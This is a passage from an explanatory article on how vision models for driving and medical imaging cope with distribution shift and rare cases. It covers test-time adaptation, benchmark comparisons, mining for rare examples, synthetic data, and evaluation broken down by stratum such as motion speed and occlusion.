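Test-time adaptation changes a trained network as deployment images arrive, without going back to the training data. The mildest version only updates the statistics used by batch normalisation layers, which many networks contain. These layers subtract a feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, and in deployment they normally use the values stored during training. Suppose a feature that responds to edges has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clear days, but 6 and 2 in fog. A fairly strong edge in fog might produce a value of 8. The clear-day statistics turn this into (8 − 10) / 4 = −0.5, which is below average, while the fog statistics turn it into (8 − 6) / 2 = +1, the same normalised value the edge would have had in clear air.

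This correction assumes that the weather changed and the contents of the scenes did not. If a car leaves a quiet suburb for a motorway, a feature that responds to fast motion will have a higher average because there is more fast motion. Recomputing the average then makes ordinary motorway speeds look like suburban ones. The statistics alone are not enough to tell which change occurred.

*Tent* (2020) introduced a method that also trains on the incoming images. It minimises the entropy of the network's predictions,

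H = −Σ p_c × log(p_c)

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. A prediction of 60% pedestrian and 40% signpost has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Lowering the entropy therefore makes the network more certain of whatever it already favours. To limit the damage this could do, Tent changes only the scale and shift that each batch normalisation layer applies after normalising, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes.

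Entropy minimisation has much the same weakness as pseudo-labels. If the object in the example is a signpost, every update makes the wrong answer more certain. A network could reach zero entropy by giving the same confident answer to every image. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), another survey, reports that errors can accumulate during adaptation and that training on high-entropy images can reduce accuracy. A follow-up method, EATA, therefore updates only on images whose entropy is below a threshold. This probably makes adaptation more stable, but the network then adapts least to the scenes that are hardest for it.

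A safety engineer would also object that the network on the road has changed since it passed the tests. Its behaviour depends on the data it has processed since then, so a drive through an empty tunnel could change how it handles the next junction.

### DomainBed

Papers that introduce a method usually report that it works, so comparisons by people who tune every method equally are better evidence. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common benchmark for domain generalisation. The methods it compares train without images from the test domain, but several, including DANN and CORAL, were developed for domain adaptation.

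The paper compared nine methods on seven image datasets under identical conditions. One of the nine was ordinary training on the pooled data, which performed as well as the state of the art and better than any published result up to then. The rule for choosing the final model mattered too. Ordinary training averaged these accuracies under three rules:

| Data used to choose the model | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the most affected dataset |
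|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 34.2% |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 68.9% | 58.5% |

The last rule uses labels that a team adapting a model to unlabelled deployment data would not have. On one dataset, the choice of rule changed accuracy by 24 points with the same training method. Researchers who chose their settings on the test domain without disclosing it could therefore report a large improvement from a method that has no effect.

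### Tumour slides from a new hospital

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran the corresponding test with unlabelled data in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets and ran more than 600 experiments, tuning each method separately on each dataset.

Their clearest success was on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The network classifies small patches of tissue by whether they contain a tumour. It trains on labelled patches from three hospitals and is tested on patches from another, where laboratory staff stain the tissue slightly differently. Butler and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of shift, in which the disease is equally common but looks different under different equipment. Adaptation should handle it better than a change in the mix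 of cases. Each adaptation method also received about 600,000 unlabelled patches from the new hospital, none of them in the test set.

| Method | Training hospitals | New hospital | Spread between runs at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no image alterations | 85.8 | 70.8 | 7.2 |
| Ordinary training | 90.6 | 82.0 | 7.4 |
| CORAL | 90.4 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| DANN | 86.9 | 68.4 | 9.2 |
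| Pseudo-labels, updated at every batch | 91.3 | 67.7 | 8.2 |
| FixMatch | 91.3 | 71.0 | 4.9 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 | 1.7 |
| SwAV pretraining | 92.3 | 91.4 | 2.0 |

(Accuracies are in percent, and the spread is the standard deviation over repeated runs, in points.)

SwAV almost closed the gap, reducing the drop at the new hospital from 8.6 points to 0.9. It pretrains the network by sorting the unlabelled patches into clusters, then fine-tunes it on the labelled patches. It avoids the spread of false labels, perhaps because it doesn't guess which unlabelled patches contain tumours.

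Randomly altering the training images gained 11 points without any data from the new hospital. The alterations include colour changes, which imitate differences in staining. A team that knows what will differ in deployment should try this first, because it is much simpler than adaptation.

The other four methods did worse than ordinary training, though CORAL's shortfall is small compared with the variation between runs. Basic pseudo-labelling lost 14 points at the new hospital but gained slightly at the training hospitals, so a team that tested only on data from the training hospitals would have mistaken the change for an improvement. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that updating pseudo-labels from the start of training does harm, because Noisy Student, whose teacher finishes training before it assigns labels, did much better than FixMatch.

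Even here, the published figure is an average over patches, so it doesn't show how much of SwAV's gain came from finding more tumours and how much from raising fewer false alarms.

### Worst regions and crowded fields

Three of the other image datasets are closer to the problem of rare and crowded cases. In one, the network classifies land use in satellite images from later years, and its score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it is least accurate. In another, the network estimates household wealth from satellite images of new countries, and its score is the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas. In the third, it must find every head of wheat in photographs of densely planted fields at new sites.

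| Method | Land use, worst region (%) | Wealth, worse of urban and rural | Wheat heads, average over sites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.8 | 0.49 | 50.5 |
| CORAL | 34.1 | 0.36 | not tested |
| DANN | 34.6 | 0.33 | not tested |
| Pseudo-labels, updated at every batch | 33.7 | not tested | 42.7 |
| FixMatch | 32.1 | 0.30 | not tested |
| Noisy Student | 37.8 | 0.42 | 49.3 |
| SwAV pretraining | 36.3 | 0.45 | not tested |
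| Ordinary training with the true labels added | 58.7 | not tested | not tested |

The land-use column has the best evidence on whether unlabelled data can replace labels. Noisy Student, which used the additional images without labels, gained 3 points in the worst region. Ordinary training gained 24 points, about eight times as much, when Sagawa and colleagues included the true labels for those images.

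No method beat ordinary training at predicting wealth or detecting wheat. Wheat is the only detection task of the eight, so it is the closest to finding pedestrians in a crowd. Part of the difficulty with wheat is that the methods that succeeded on other tasks rely on altering images, and cropping a photograph of a field can remove some of the boxes that the network should predict. Sagawa and colleagues therefore did not alter the wheat images. Pseudo-labelling is also awkward for tasks with numerical answers, such as wealth or optical flow, because a single predicted number has no class probabilities to separate confident answers from doubtful ones.

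A fourth dataset consisted of animal photographs taken by automatic cameras. Its unlabelled images came from 3,215 other cameras, not from the test cameras. None of the methods helped, but adding true labels for these images raised the score from 32.2 to 44.0 on a 100-point scale.

Sagawa and colleagues checked their implementations on DomainNet, a standard adaptation benchmark, where every method except CORAL beat ordinary training at going from photographs to sketches. It seems more likely that the standard benchmarks are unusually favourable than that the methods were implemented badly. The team's own test also favoured the methods in one respect, because they chose settings using labelled data from a further domain, which many real teams would lack.

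Both comparisons are about five years old. Many of the WILDS networks were pretrained on ImageNet and still generalised poorly, but later models were pretrained on far more varied images. These models should produce better pseudo-labels and may need less adaptation. Sagawa and colleagues thought that broad pretraining and unlabelled data from the specific task might work well together, and I expect that to hold mainly for changes in appearance.

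### From clear weather to fog and snow

WILDS has no driving dataset, so applying its results to driving in bad weather is an inference. Fog and snow change how a scene looks, much as a new stain changes how a tissue sample looks, and adaptation has the best chance of correcting this change. They also change what is in the scene. If fewer people cycle in snow, a network with aligned features will tend to detect cyclists who aren't there. No training method can recover distant objects that thick fog hides completely.

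Average error over snowy images can fall even when adaptation makes a system worse at detecting a rare class. In an invented example, vehicles are 90% of the objects and pedestrians 10%. Adaptation lowers the error on vehicles from 10% to 6% but raises the error on pedestrians from 30% to 45%. The average error still falls, from 12% to 9.9%.

| | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
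| Before adaptation | 10% | 30% | 12.0% |
| After adaptation | 6% | 45% | 9.9% |

The average improves by 2 points while the network misses half as many pedestrians again. Pseudo-labels could easily produce this pattern, since they are most accurate for the common class. A team needs labelled snowy pedestrians to detect it. (Whether one can estimate error without any labels is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

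Once a team has some deployment labels, it can also train on them. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a weighted combination of the error on a few deployment examples and the error on many training examples. According to their bound, the best weight on the training examples falls as deployment labels accumulate and eventually reaches zero. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features and a large distance between the training and deployment data, the weight reaches zero at about 3,130 labelled deployment examples, after which even an unlimited supply of the original training data would do more harm than good. This figure depends on a loose bound and would be much higher for a deep network. It also assumes that the deployment examples are drawn at random, so 3,130 of them would include only about 31 of a case that makes up 1% of the total.

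## Which extra examples are worth collecting, labelling or simulating?

Labelling random deployment images spends most of the budget on ordinary scenes. A team can instead search its unlabelled recordings for the scenes most worth labelling, or create artificial examples if the recordings contain too few of them.

### How Waymo searched for rare vehicles

Jiang and colleagues, whose lidar study supplied the distinction between rare and hard cases, tested what such a search should look for. They gave a detector the human labels for a random 10% of the training segments in Waymo's public dataset and hid the labels for the other 90%. They then used each search method to choose 1,268 tracks for human labelling, about 3% of the tracks whose labels were hidden. A track follows one object through a whole segment, and annotators label it in one go, so the labelling cost depends on the number of tracks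 rather than frames.

Their main method has five steps:

1. Train the detector on the labelled 10%.
2. Run it on all the recordings and reduce its internal features for each detected object to 10 numbers.
3. Fit a density model, which learns which combinations of these numbers are common.
4. Send the objects with the lowest density to human annotators, one track at a time, until the budget runs out.
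5. Let a machine label the remaining tracks, then retrain the detector on everything.

The density model is a normalising flow, a reversible function that turns the features x into numbers z that follow a bell curve. The density of an object is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

where the last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x. The rareness score is −log p(x). Suppose there is only one feature and the function is z = (x − 5) / 2. An object with x = 5 has a density of 0.20 and a score of 1.6, while one with x = 11 has a density of 0.002 and a score of 6.1. A real flow learns a much more flexible function, so it can also give low densities to objects that fall between two common types.

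Using features instead of raw sensor data matters for much the same reason as with importance weights. Jiang and colleagues note that flows trained directly on images mainly learn local pixel patterns, and that earlier researchers found such flows gave unfamiliar images higher densities than familiar ones.

The objects with the lowest densities included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. They also included some boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly, so the search can also help find labelling mistakes.

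### Rare objects and wrong answers

The dataset has no list of rare vehicles, so Jiang and colleagues used vehicles over 7 metres long as a stand-in. The table gives average precision on a 100-point scale. In every row except the first, the detector itself labelled all the tracks that humans did not.

| Tracks sent to human annotators | Large vehicles among them | All vehicles | Large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
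| None, and no machine labels | – | 84.5 | 37.8 |
| None | – | 85.4 | 35.0 |
| Random | 2.6% | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Those the detector got most wrong | not reported | 86.5 | 34.1 |
| Those on which five detectors disagreed most | 13.7% | 86.9 | 35.3 |
| The same, without distant or sparse objects | 24.6% | 88.6 | 47.8 |
| Lowest density | 30.6% | 88.2 | 48.3 |
| Largest predicted boxes | not reported | 86.5 | 49.8 |
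| Vehicles known to be over 7 metres | all | 86.9 | 58.3 |

Choosing the objects that the detector got most wrong raised overall precision less than random choice did, even though the hidden labels were used to find those objects. Precision on large vehicles was no better than with no extra human labels. Choosing the objects with the lowest density raised precision on large vehicles by 13 points over random choice.

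Jiang and colleagues think this happens because the worst errors are mostly on ambiguous objects, such as distant or hidden cars, where more examples don't help. Similarly, in the running example, if blur causes 10 of the 30 points of error on fast scenes, at least a third of the errors a team collects from those scenes can't be fixed by more training. The share is probably higher among the worst errors.

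The two rows based on disagreement are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in a filter, which discards objects with few lidar points or at long range. Without the filter, the search found about 174 large vehicles, compared with 33 for random choice, yet the detector got no better at them. Adding the filter raised precision on large vehicles by 12.5 points. The filter favours large vehicles directly, since a nearby lorry returns more lidar points than a nearby car. But precision on vehicles between 3 and 7 metres long also rose, from 87.9 to 89.3, so this bias can't explain all of the benefit.

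Picking the largest predicted boxes did slightly better on large vehicles than the density search, and it needed no density model. Jiang and colleagues reply that it did worse overall and probably misses other kinds of rare cases. I think both points are right. A team that knows which rare case it wants should search for that case directly, and density search is more useful for cases nobody has listed.

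The last row shows how much a perfect search could gain. About 1,100 of the roughly 42,000 tracks in the hidden recordings were large vehicles. A budget of 1,268 was therefore enough to label nearly all the large vehicles, but the density search found only about 390, or a third.

### Automatic labels on rare objects

In a second set of tests, a stronger system labelled the tracks that humans did not. It was trained on the same 10% of segments, but it used five lidar frames at once and refined its boxes after linking them into tracks. The mined tracks in this table are those with the lowest density. In most rows, they were chosen after distant and sparse objects had been discarded.

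| Human labels | All vehicles | Large vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of segments | 90.2 | 41.9 |
| 10% of segments and 3% of other tracks, unfiltered | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| 10% of segments and 3% of other tracks | 90.4 | 57.1 |
| 10% of segments and 6% of other tracks | 90.4 | 61.2 |
| 10% of segments and 9% of other tracks | 90.5 | 60.6 |
| Everything | 89.5 | 60.2 |

The detector trained with automatic labels for 90% of the segments scored slightly higher overall than one trained entirely on human labels, but 18 points lower on large vehicles. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that human labelling was a waste of money. Adding the weaker machine labels in the first table lowered precision on large vehicles from 37.8 to 35.0. This is the weakness of pseudo-labels described in the previous section.

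Adding human labels for 3% of the remaining tracks recovered most of the loss. The paper's summary gives the gain as 31%, which matches the starting score of 43.6 in one of its charts, but the 41.9 in its table would make it 36%. With 6% of the remaining tracks labelled, the detector matched full supervision using 16% of the human labels. The score fell from 61.2 to 60.6 when the budget grew to 9%, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise.

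Whether mining matches full supervision depends on how much overlap a correct box must have. The scores above count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50% of the total space the two cover. When Jiang and colleagues required 70%, full supervision scored 45.8 on large vehicles, compared with 41.5 to 44.3 for the three mining budgets. On the 5% of vehicles with the lowest densities, the scores were 17.8 and 12.6 to 15.2, respectively.

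Rare pedestrians remained very difficult. With an extra 10% of tracks labelled, mining scored 6.0 on the rarest 5% of pedestrians and random choice scored 3.8, but even full supervision reached only 11.1. Labelling errors in the ground truth may explain some of these low scores, because they tend to have low densities and so can be counted as rare. The test also uses a density model to define which pedestrians are rare, so it partly evaluates the method by the method's own definition of rarity.

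### Searching with words

If a detector computes the same features for two objects, such as a fire engine and a delivery lorry, they will have the same density and a density search can't separate them. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, can provide distinctions that don't depend on the detector.

*VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) presents such a search, developed at the driverless-car company Cruise. One model describes the unusual road users in each camera image, and a second turns the description into keywords such as "construction truck". The program counts how often each keyword occurs in the whole collection and ranks each scene by its rarest keyword. Ranking by the average frequency of a scene's keywords would work badly, because a street with one unusual vehicle usually has many ordinary ones.

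Ye and colleagues don't use the model to judge which scenes are rare, because its estimates of rarity depend on its training data. A snowplough might be rare on the web but common in recordings from a northern city.

They followed Waymo's design, with 10% of the data labelled and another 3% chosen by each search, but used a different detector. The table gives average precision.

| Search | All vehicles | Vehicles of 8 m or more | Vehicles of 10 m or more | All pedestrians | Pedestrians up to 1.4 m | Pedestrians up to 1.2 m |
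|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between five detectors | 62.5 | 27.1 | 16.7 | 66.4 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| Keywords | 63.0 | 38.0 | 25.2 | 65.2 | 18.7 | 9.6 |
| Both | 62.9 | 39.3 | 25.1 | 65.4 | 21.6 | 11.6 |

The keyword search gained about 11 points on vehicles of 8 metres or more, but not on the shortest pedestrians. The paper calls its baseline D-REM, Jiang's name for the density search, but describes a method based on disagreement between five detectors, so the table is not evidence that the keyword search beats the density search.

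To combine the two signals, Ye and colleagues first select every scene that no other scene beats on both. If three scenes score (9, 2), (3, 8) and (2, 1), they take the first two, then repeat the comparison on the rest. This way, they don't have to decide how much each signal should count. Combining the signals helped because large vehicles tend to cause disagreement, while keywords can pick out objects of ordinary size, such as a detached trailer or a small dump truck.

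The model's descriptions are sometimes wrong. In one scene, it mentioned a badly parked van but missed a fire engine, and in another it mistook a yellow wall for a yellow truck. Ye and colleagues point out that some mistakes are harmless, because an object that is hard to describe tends to get an odd keyword, which is enough to select the scene.

One can also test the search itself, without training a detector afterwards. *SearchAD* (2026) is a benchmark for finding rare objects and scenes in driving images from a written query or an example picture. Earlier tests of retrieval models mostly used landmarks or everyday photographs. According to the paper, carmakers need search because they can't collect data from customers' cars on a large scale unless they can filter out the ordinary driving.

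### Mobileye's Meteor

Mobileye says it has automated the whole process. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Meteor, an in-house system that searches for types of failure rather than single rare objects. The paper relies on the company's own claims and gives no accuracy figures.

According to the company, a vision-language model has written a description of about 120 words for every clip in an archive of millions of hours, and has scored each clip for properties such as rarity and visibility. Meteor examines a failure of the current perception model and proposes a cause, such as that the model recognises a person only when the head, torso and legs are all visible. It then searches the archive for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and runs the perception model on the clips it finds. If the loss is much higher than average, Meteor accepts the explanation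 and adds the clips to the training data.

The stated aim is to minimise

max over scenarios s of (average loss on variations of s)

This resembles group DRO, except that Meteor proposes the groups itself instead of starting from a fixed list, and it adds new examples instead of only increasing the weight on old ones. Adding new examples is important because extra weight has little effect on examples that a network has already memorised.

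Testing a failure on similar clips should remove one-off errors and wrong labels, which is an improvement on collecting the worst mistakes. But it does not separate rare cases from ambiguous ones. A model will repeatedly fail on people when only a sleeve is visible, and training on more such examples may not help. To tell the difference, Mobileye would have to train on some of the retrieved clips and check whether error decreases on the rest.

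As described, Meteor has two further weaknesses. It searches for failures in the training set, where a large network may make few errors. It also needs correct labels to measure the loss on the clips it retrieves. If the labels are generated automatically, which the piece mentions in passing, they may be least reliable on the cases Meteor is meant to find.

When the archive holds too few examples, a companion system called Genario generates synthetic scenes and varies their weather, lighting and layout. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presents these scenes as an extension of real data, not a replacement. It also says Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, meaning combinations of conditions so unusual that they will hardly ever recur.

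### Simulated deer

Simulation produces images that are already labelled. In a controlled experiment with wildlife cameras, *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested how much such images can help with a rare class. The team trained a network to name the animal in a cropped photograph, and only 44 of the 13,553 training images showed deer. Deer are common at other cameras in the same collection, so the team had about 6,000 more deer images for validation and testing, which would not be possible for a truly rare species. The team also removed animals from the images used for pretraining.

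Video-game engines generated the simulated deer in varied poses, lighting and forest backgrounds. The table shows how error changed at camera locations that were not in the training data.

| Simulated deer images | Change in error on deer | Change in error on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | −28% | less than +0.5% |
| 100,000 | −39% | less than +0.5% |
| 1.4 million | −88% | +13% |

The first 120 images produced most of the useful improvement. Using 800 times as many added only 11 points to the reduction. The large improvement at 1.4 million images is misleading, because the network was then labelling many other animals as deer. Deer were rare in the training set, while the next most common class, opossums, had 2,514 images. False sightings matter a great deal for a rare species. In a collection with the same share of deer as the training set, mislabelling just 1% of the other animals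 as deer would produce about three false deer for every real one.

Beery and colleagues found that adding simulated images reduced error on deer at new camera locations but raised it at the locations used for training. The same animals visited the same cameras on different days, so test images from the training locations were often nearly identical to training images. A network that had memorised the 44 deer in the training images did well on them, while the simulated images made it learn more general features of deer. A team that tested only at its training locations would have rejected the simulated images.

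Beery and colleagues also compared other ways of adding 100,000 deer images. Repeating the 44 real photographs gave worse results than leaving the training set unbalanced, so the benefit of simulation did not come from showing the network deer more often. Cutting out the 44 deer and pasting them onto empty photographs helped a lot, even though it added no new animals. An equal mix of pasted and simulated deer worked best, reducing error on deer at new locations by 54%, to 36%, which implies a starting error of about 78%. Some of the empty backgrounds came from the test locations, which gave the pasted images an unfair advantage.

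Variety mattered as well as quantity. Varying the pose, lighting and deer model together worked better than varying any one of them, and adding night-time images had the largest single effect. About half of the real photographs were taken at night, so simulating only daytime deer would train the network to associate deer with daylight, creating a new mismatch between training and deployment.

The network's features for simulated deer formed a cluster almost entirely separate from its features for real deer. Training on the simulated deer still helped it recognise real ones, but two later projects found that narrowing this gap helped further. *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes* (2021) measured the difference in colour, texture and features, and altered the simulated images to look more like real photographs. *Domain Adaptation for Rare Classes Augmented with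 Synthetic Samples* (2021) trained the network to give real and simulated deer similar features, and reports a significant gain on deer with no notable loss on other animals. Adaptation is safer here than with unlabelled images, because both sets have labels and the method can match simulated deer with real deer.

The main cost of simulated examples is artists' work rather than annotation. Beery and colleagues say they needed a graphics artist's help to add each new species, although they expected automated 3D modelling to make this cheaper.

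### Generating the missing camera views

Newer generative methods start from a recording of a real rare event, so nobody has to build the object by hand. Dashboard videos capture many unusual events, but from only one camera, and driving models usually take input from several. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the recording car moved, then generates the views that side and rear cameras would have had. It reuses the parts of the scene that overlap with the front view for the side views, and earlier front-camera frames for the rear views, since the car has since driven past what those frames show.

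They fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, from the same family as the Alpamayo 2 model discussed earlier, and tested it in a simulator where its actions affected what it saw next. The scores measure driving rather than perception, and higher is better. (The second row appears to be fine-tuning on random trajectories alone.)

| Data used for fine-tuning | Average | Complex junctions | Uncommon vehicles | Cyclists | Work zones | Collision rate |
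|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.457 | 0.575 | 0.534 | 0.683 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.716 | 0.659 | 0.733 | 0.670 | 0.936 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.0% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.717 | 0.662 | 0.935 | 0.0% |
| The same, plus Waymo videos with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.765 | 0.689 | 0.950 | 5.6% |

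Random trajectories account for about 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise. The rare events with generated views added 0.032, two-thirds of what the same events added with real views. Almost all of that gain was at complex junctions, and the scores for uncommon vehicles and cyclists fell slightly.

The results also seem to be based on few events. The paper describes 53, but the averages and collision rates in its table match a set of 18, with complex junctions in 8, uncommon vehicles in 6, cyclists in 2 and work zones in 2. If the table uses that set, a collision rate of 11.1% means two collisions.

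Adding events from Waymo's dataset improved results in three categories but worsened them for complex junctions, leaving the average unchanged. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the Waymo videos lacking junctions with traffic cones or people directing traffic. They conclude that extra data has to match the target cases.

The generated views fit together well but are not accurate copies of the real ones. On unseen scenes, a typical pixel differed from the real one by about 22% of the full brightness range, even in the best of the five views. Some error is unavoidable because a front camera does not capture a cyclist who was only ever beside the car. The driving test barely examined this weakness, because two of the four views that Alpamayo R1 uses came from the real front camera, where most of the unusual events would be visible.

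### Cases that no search covers

Each of these methods can miss kinds of case that nobody thought to look for. The density search doesn't need a named target, but it can score only objects that the detector has found, so an overturned trailer that the detector misses completely gets no score. A vision-language model processes the image independently of the detector, so it may catch the trailer, but only if its description mentions it. Meteor handles only failures it can describe in words, and a simulator contains only what someone has modelled or recorded.

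Having people label everything in a random sample of scenes doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. It is a poor way to find a particular rare case, but it can show how much a search overlooks. If annotators find 30 unusual objects and the search would have selected 18 of them, the search is missing about 40%, and the 12 missed objects are a good starting point for improving it.

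## How should performance on hard cases be measured?

A team that has collected and labelled hard cases should keep some of them out of training and use them for testing, because an ordinary test set contains too few. In the running example, 1,000 scenes drawn from the training mix include about 50 fast ones, and the overall error of 3.4% does not show that about 15 of the errors are on those scenes.

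### Stratified evaluation

Stratified evaluation has four steps:

1. Divide the expected cases into strata before running the model on the test set.
2. Label enough test cases in each stratum, whatever its share of the recordings.
3. Report the error in each stratum and the number of separate test cases behind it.
4. Recombine the errors for any deployment mix, using the weighted sum from the first section.

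Because of the last step, the test set doesn't need to have the same proportions as deployment. With 950 slow and 50 fast test scenes, the estimated deployment error of 13.2% has a typical random error of 2.6 percentage points. With 500 of each, which takes the same number of labels, the typical random error is 0.9 points.

The table shows such a report for the original model and for the one retrained with more fast scenes. The last three columns recombine the same two error rates for different deployments.

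| Model | 500 slow scenes | 500 fast scenes | 5% fast | 20% fast | 40% fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 errors (2%) | 150 errors (30%) | 3.4% | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| Retrained | 15 errors (3%) | 60 errors (12%) | 3.45% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

The retrained model is better wherever fast scenes make up more than 5.3% of deployment.

Strata should be chosen before anyone looks at the errors, because chance alone produces groups that look weak. Suppose a model errs on exactly 10% of every kind of scene, and a team divides 1,000 test scenes into 20 strata of 50. There is a 39% probability that at least one stratum will show an error rate of 20% or more. A team that looks through the errors before drawing the boundaries will find groups like this and may spend money trying to fix them. It could also move a boundary until a real weakness disappears from the results.

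### Speed bands in Sintel

The benchmark based on the animated film Sintel has long reported error separately for pixels that move less than 10 pixels per frame, 10 to 40, and more than 40. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *mpi sintel flow*, errors are about 45 times as large for the fastest group as for the slowest, and about 8 times as large in regions visible in only one of the two frames as in regions visible in both. These ratios probably describe the first methods tested on the film, so they indicate which cases are hard rather than how accurate current methods are.

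Most pixels in the film move slowly. *FlyingDrones* (2026) measured a median displacement of 3.9 pixels and a mean of 13.4, with only 1.6% of pixels moving more than 100. Fast pixels still contribute disproportionately to the average endpoint error, because their errors can be much larger. In the FlowNetC results broken down earlier, motion above 40 pixels accounted for 55% of the average error, although only about a tenth of the film's pixels move that fast. A large improvement on slow pixels might therefore barely change the average.

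Counting wrong pixels instead of averaging distances discards most of the information about how large the errors are. KITTI's usual measure counts a pixel as wrong if the prediction is off by at least 3 pixels and by at least 5% of the true displacement, so a miss by 10 pixels and a miss by 100 count the same. Under this measure, a program that always predicted no motion would also be counted as right on every pixel that moves less than 3 pixels, which includes the 21% of Sintel's pixels that move less than one.

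Splitting error by speed of motion can change which model a team should use. *TinyFlow* (2026) compares two small networks, TinyFlow and EdgeFlowNet, for devices with little computing power. TinyFlow has the lower average error on Sintel. Its error is lower by 0.07 pixels on motion below 10 pixels and by 1.23 on motion between 10 and 40. EdgeFlowNet's error is lower by 0.51 between 40 and 80 pixels, and TinyFlow's is lower again above 80. EdgeFlowNet is therefore the better choice for a camera that mostly sees motion between 40 and 80 pixels, despite its higher average error.

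The ranking also reverses in *A synthetic tubular image dataset with material correspondences and mechanical annotations* (2026), which has images of deforming surfaces. When the camera moved, RAFT had an average error of about 0.19 pixels and DIS, a classical method without a trained network, had 0.21. When the camera stood still, DIS had about 0.04 and RAFT about 0.05. Averaged over all frames, DIS has the lower error only if the camera is still in more than about three-quarters of them.

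Papers on leading models often give only averages. *FreeFlow* (Bargatin, Yakovenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on Sintel, with an error of 0.68 pixels on the version without added blur and haze and 1.48 on the version with them, compared with 1.61 and 2.86 for RAFT. Its comparison table doesn't separate errors by speed, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from fast motion. KITTI scores background and foreground separately, which let Zhang and colleagues see that their model's remaining weakness on KITTI lay mainly in foreground motion. They add that KITTI's labels are imprecise around the edges of objects, so the scores don't fully reflect their model's sharper edges.

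### Light and heavy occlusion

CityPersons, a pedestrian benchmark built on the Cityscapes street images, groups pedestrians by how much of their body is visible. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, compiled results for detectors from 2018 to 2022. A detector misses fewer people if it is allowed more false alarms, so the benchmark measures the share missed at nine settings, from 0.01 to 1 false alarm per image, and takes the geometric mean. The table gives this miss rate in percent for people at least 50 pixels tall.

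| Detector | "Reasonable" (65% or more visible) | "Bare" (90% or more) | "Partial" (65% to 90%) | "Heavy" (under 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 11.0 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 49.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 9.2 | – | – | 36.9 |
| APD | 8.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 46.6 |
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 43.9 |
| F2DNet | 8.7 | – | – | 32.6 |

Researchers usually rank detectors by the first column, where APD and F2DNet differ by 0.1 points. On heavily hidden people they differ by 14.

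In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), which uses KITTI, a newer detector still misses 27% of largely hidden pedestrians but only 3% of fully visible ones. These are plain miss rates on different images, so they can't be compared with those in the table. The paper is about a score that flags whether a person is partly hidden, and its evaluation shows two pitfalls in measuring performance by stratum.

The first tests covered only people the detector had found, which left out many of the most hidden ones. On that set, the score ranked a heavily hidden person above a visible one with a probability of 0.909. The figure fell to 0.888 when the test used hand-drawn boxes for all 709 annotated pedestrians. This drop is small, but a subset defined by a model's own output will generally leave out its worst failures. It is also better to count distinct pedestrians than detections, because the same person appears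 in several frames. Between 5 and 10 metres, the 26 detections of heavily hidden people showed only 10 different pedestrians.

Feifel and colleagues object to the visibility bands because the "reasonable" set can leave out a partly hidden person directly in front of the car while including someone far away on the pavement. They propose strata based on what the car has to do. For a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road, they add a 2-metre margin, 4 metres between the rear axle and the front of the car, 12 metres of braking and 4 metres travelled while the computer reacts, for a total of 22 metres. An adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in the Cityscapes images. Clearly visible people at least that tall form the foreground stratum, and smaller ones form the background. They group hidden people separately by whether other pedestrians, objects or both are in the way, because these cases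 call for different remedies.

Pose and viewing angle are worth stratifying by, as well as visibility. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several pedestrian detectors and found higher miss rates for people standing with their legs together, who are often waiting at a crossing, and for people seen from the side. Common cases can also be harder than rare ones. The detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent elbows, although straight elbows were three times as common in the data.

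### FlowFactor

Speed bands show where a model fails but not why, since fast motion in a film often comes with blur, occlusion and changing light. Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026), in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models*, built a test set called FlowFactor to separate some of these causes. It has 1,000 pairs of real video frames, 250 for each of four difficulties:

- **Large displacement:** the marked points move at least 25 pixels.
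- **Occlusion:** points leave the picture in half of the pairs, and another object covers them in the other half.
- **Repetitive texture:** many parts of the scene look alike, so a small patch could match several places.
- **Lighting:** nothing moves, but the brightness, shadows or glare change, so the right answer is zero everywhere.

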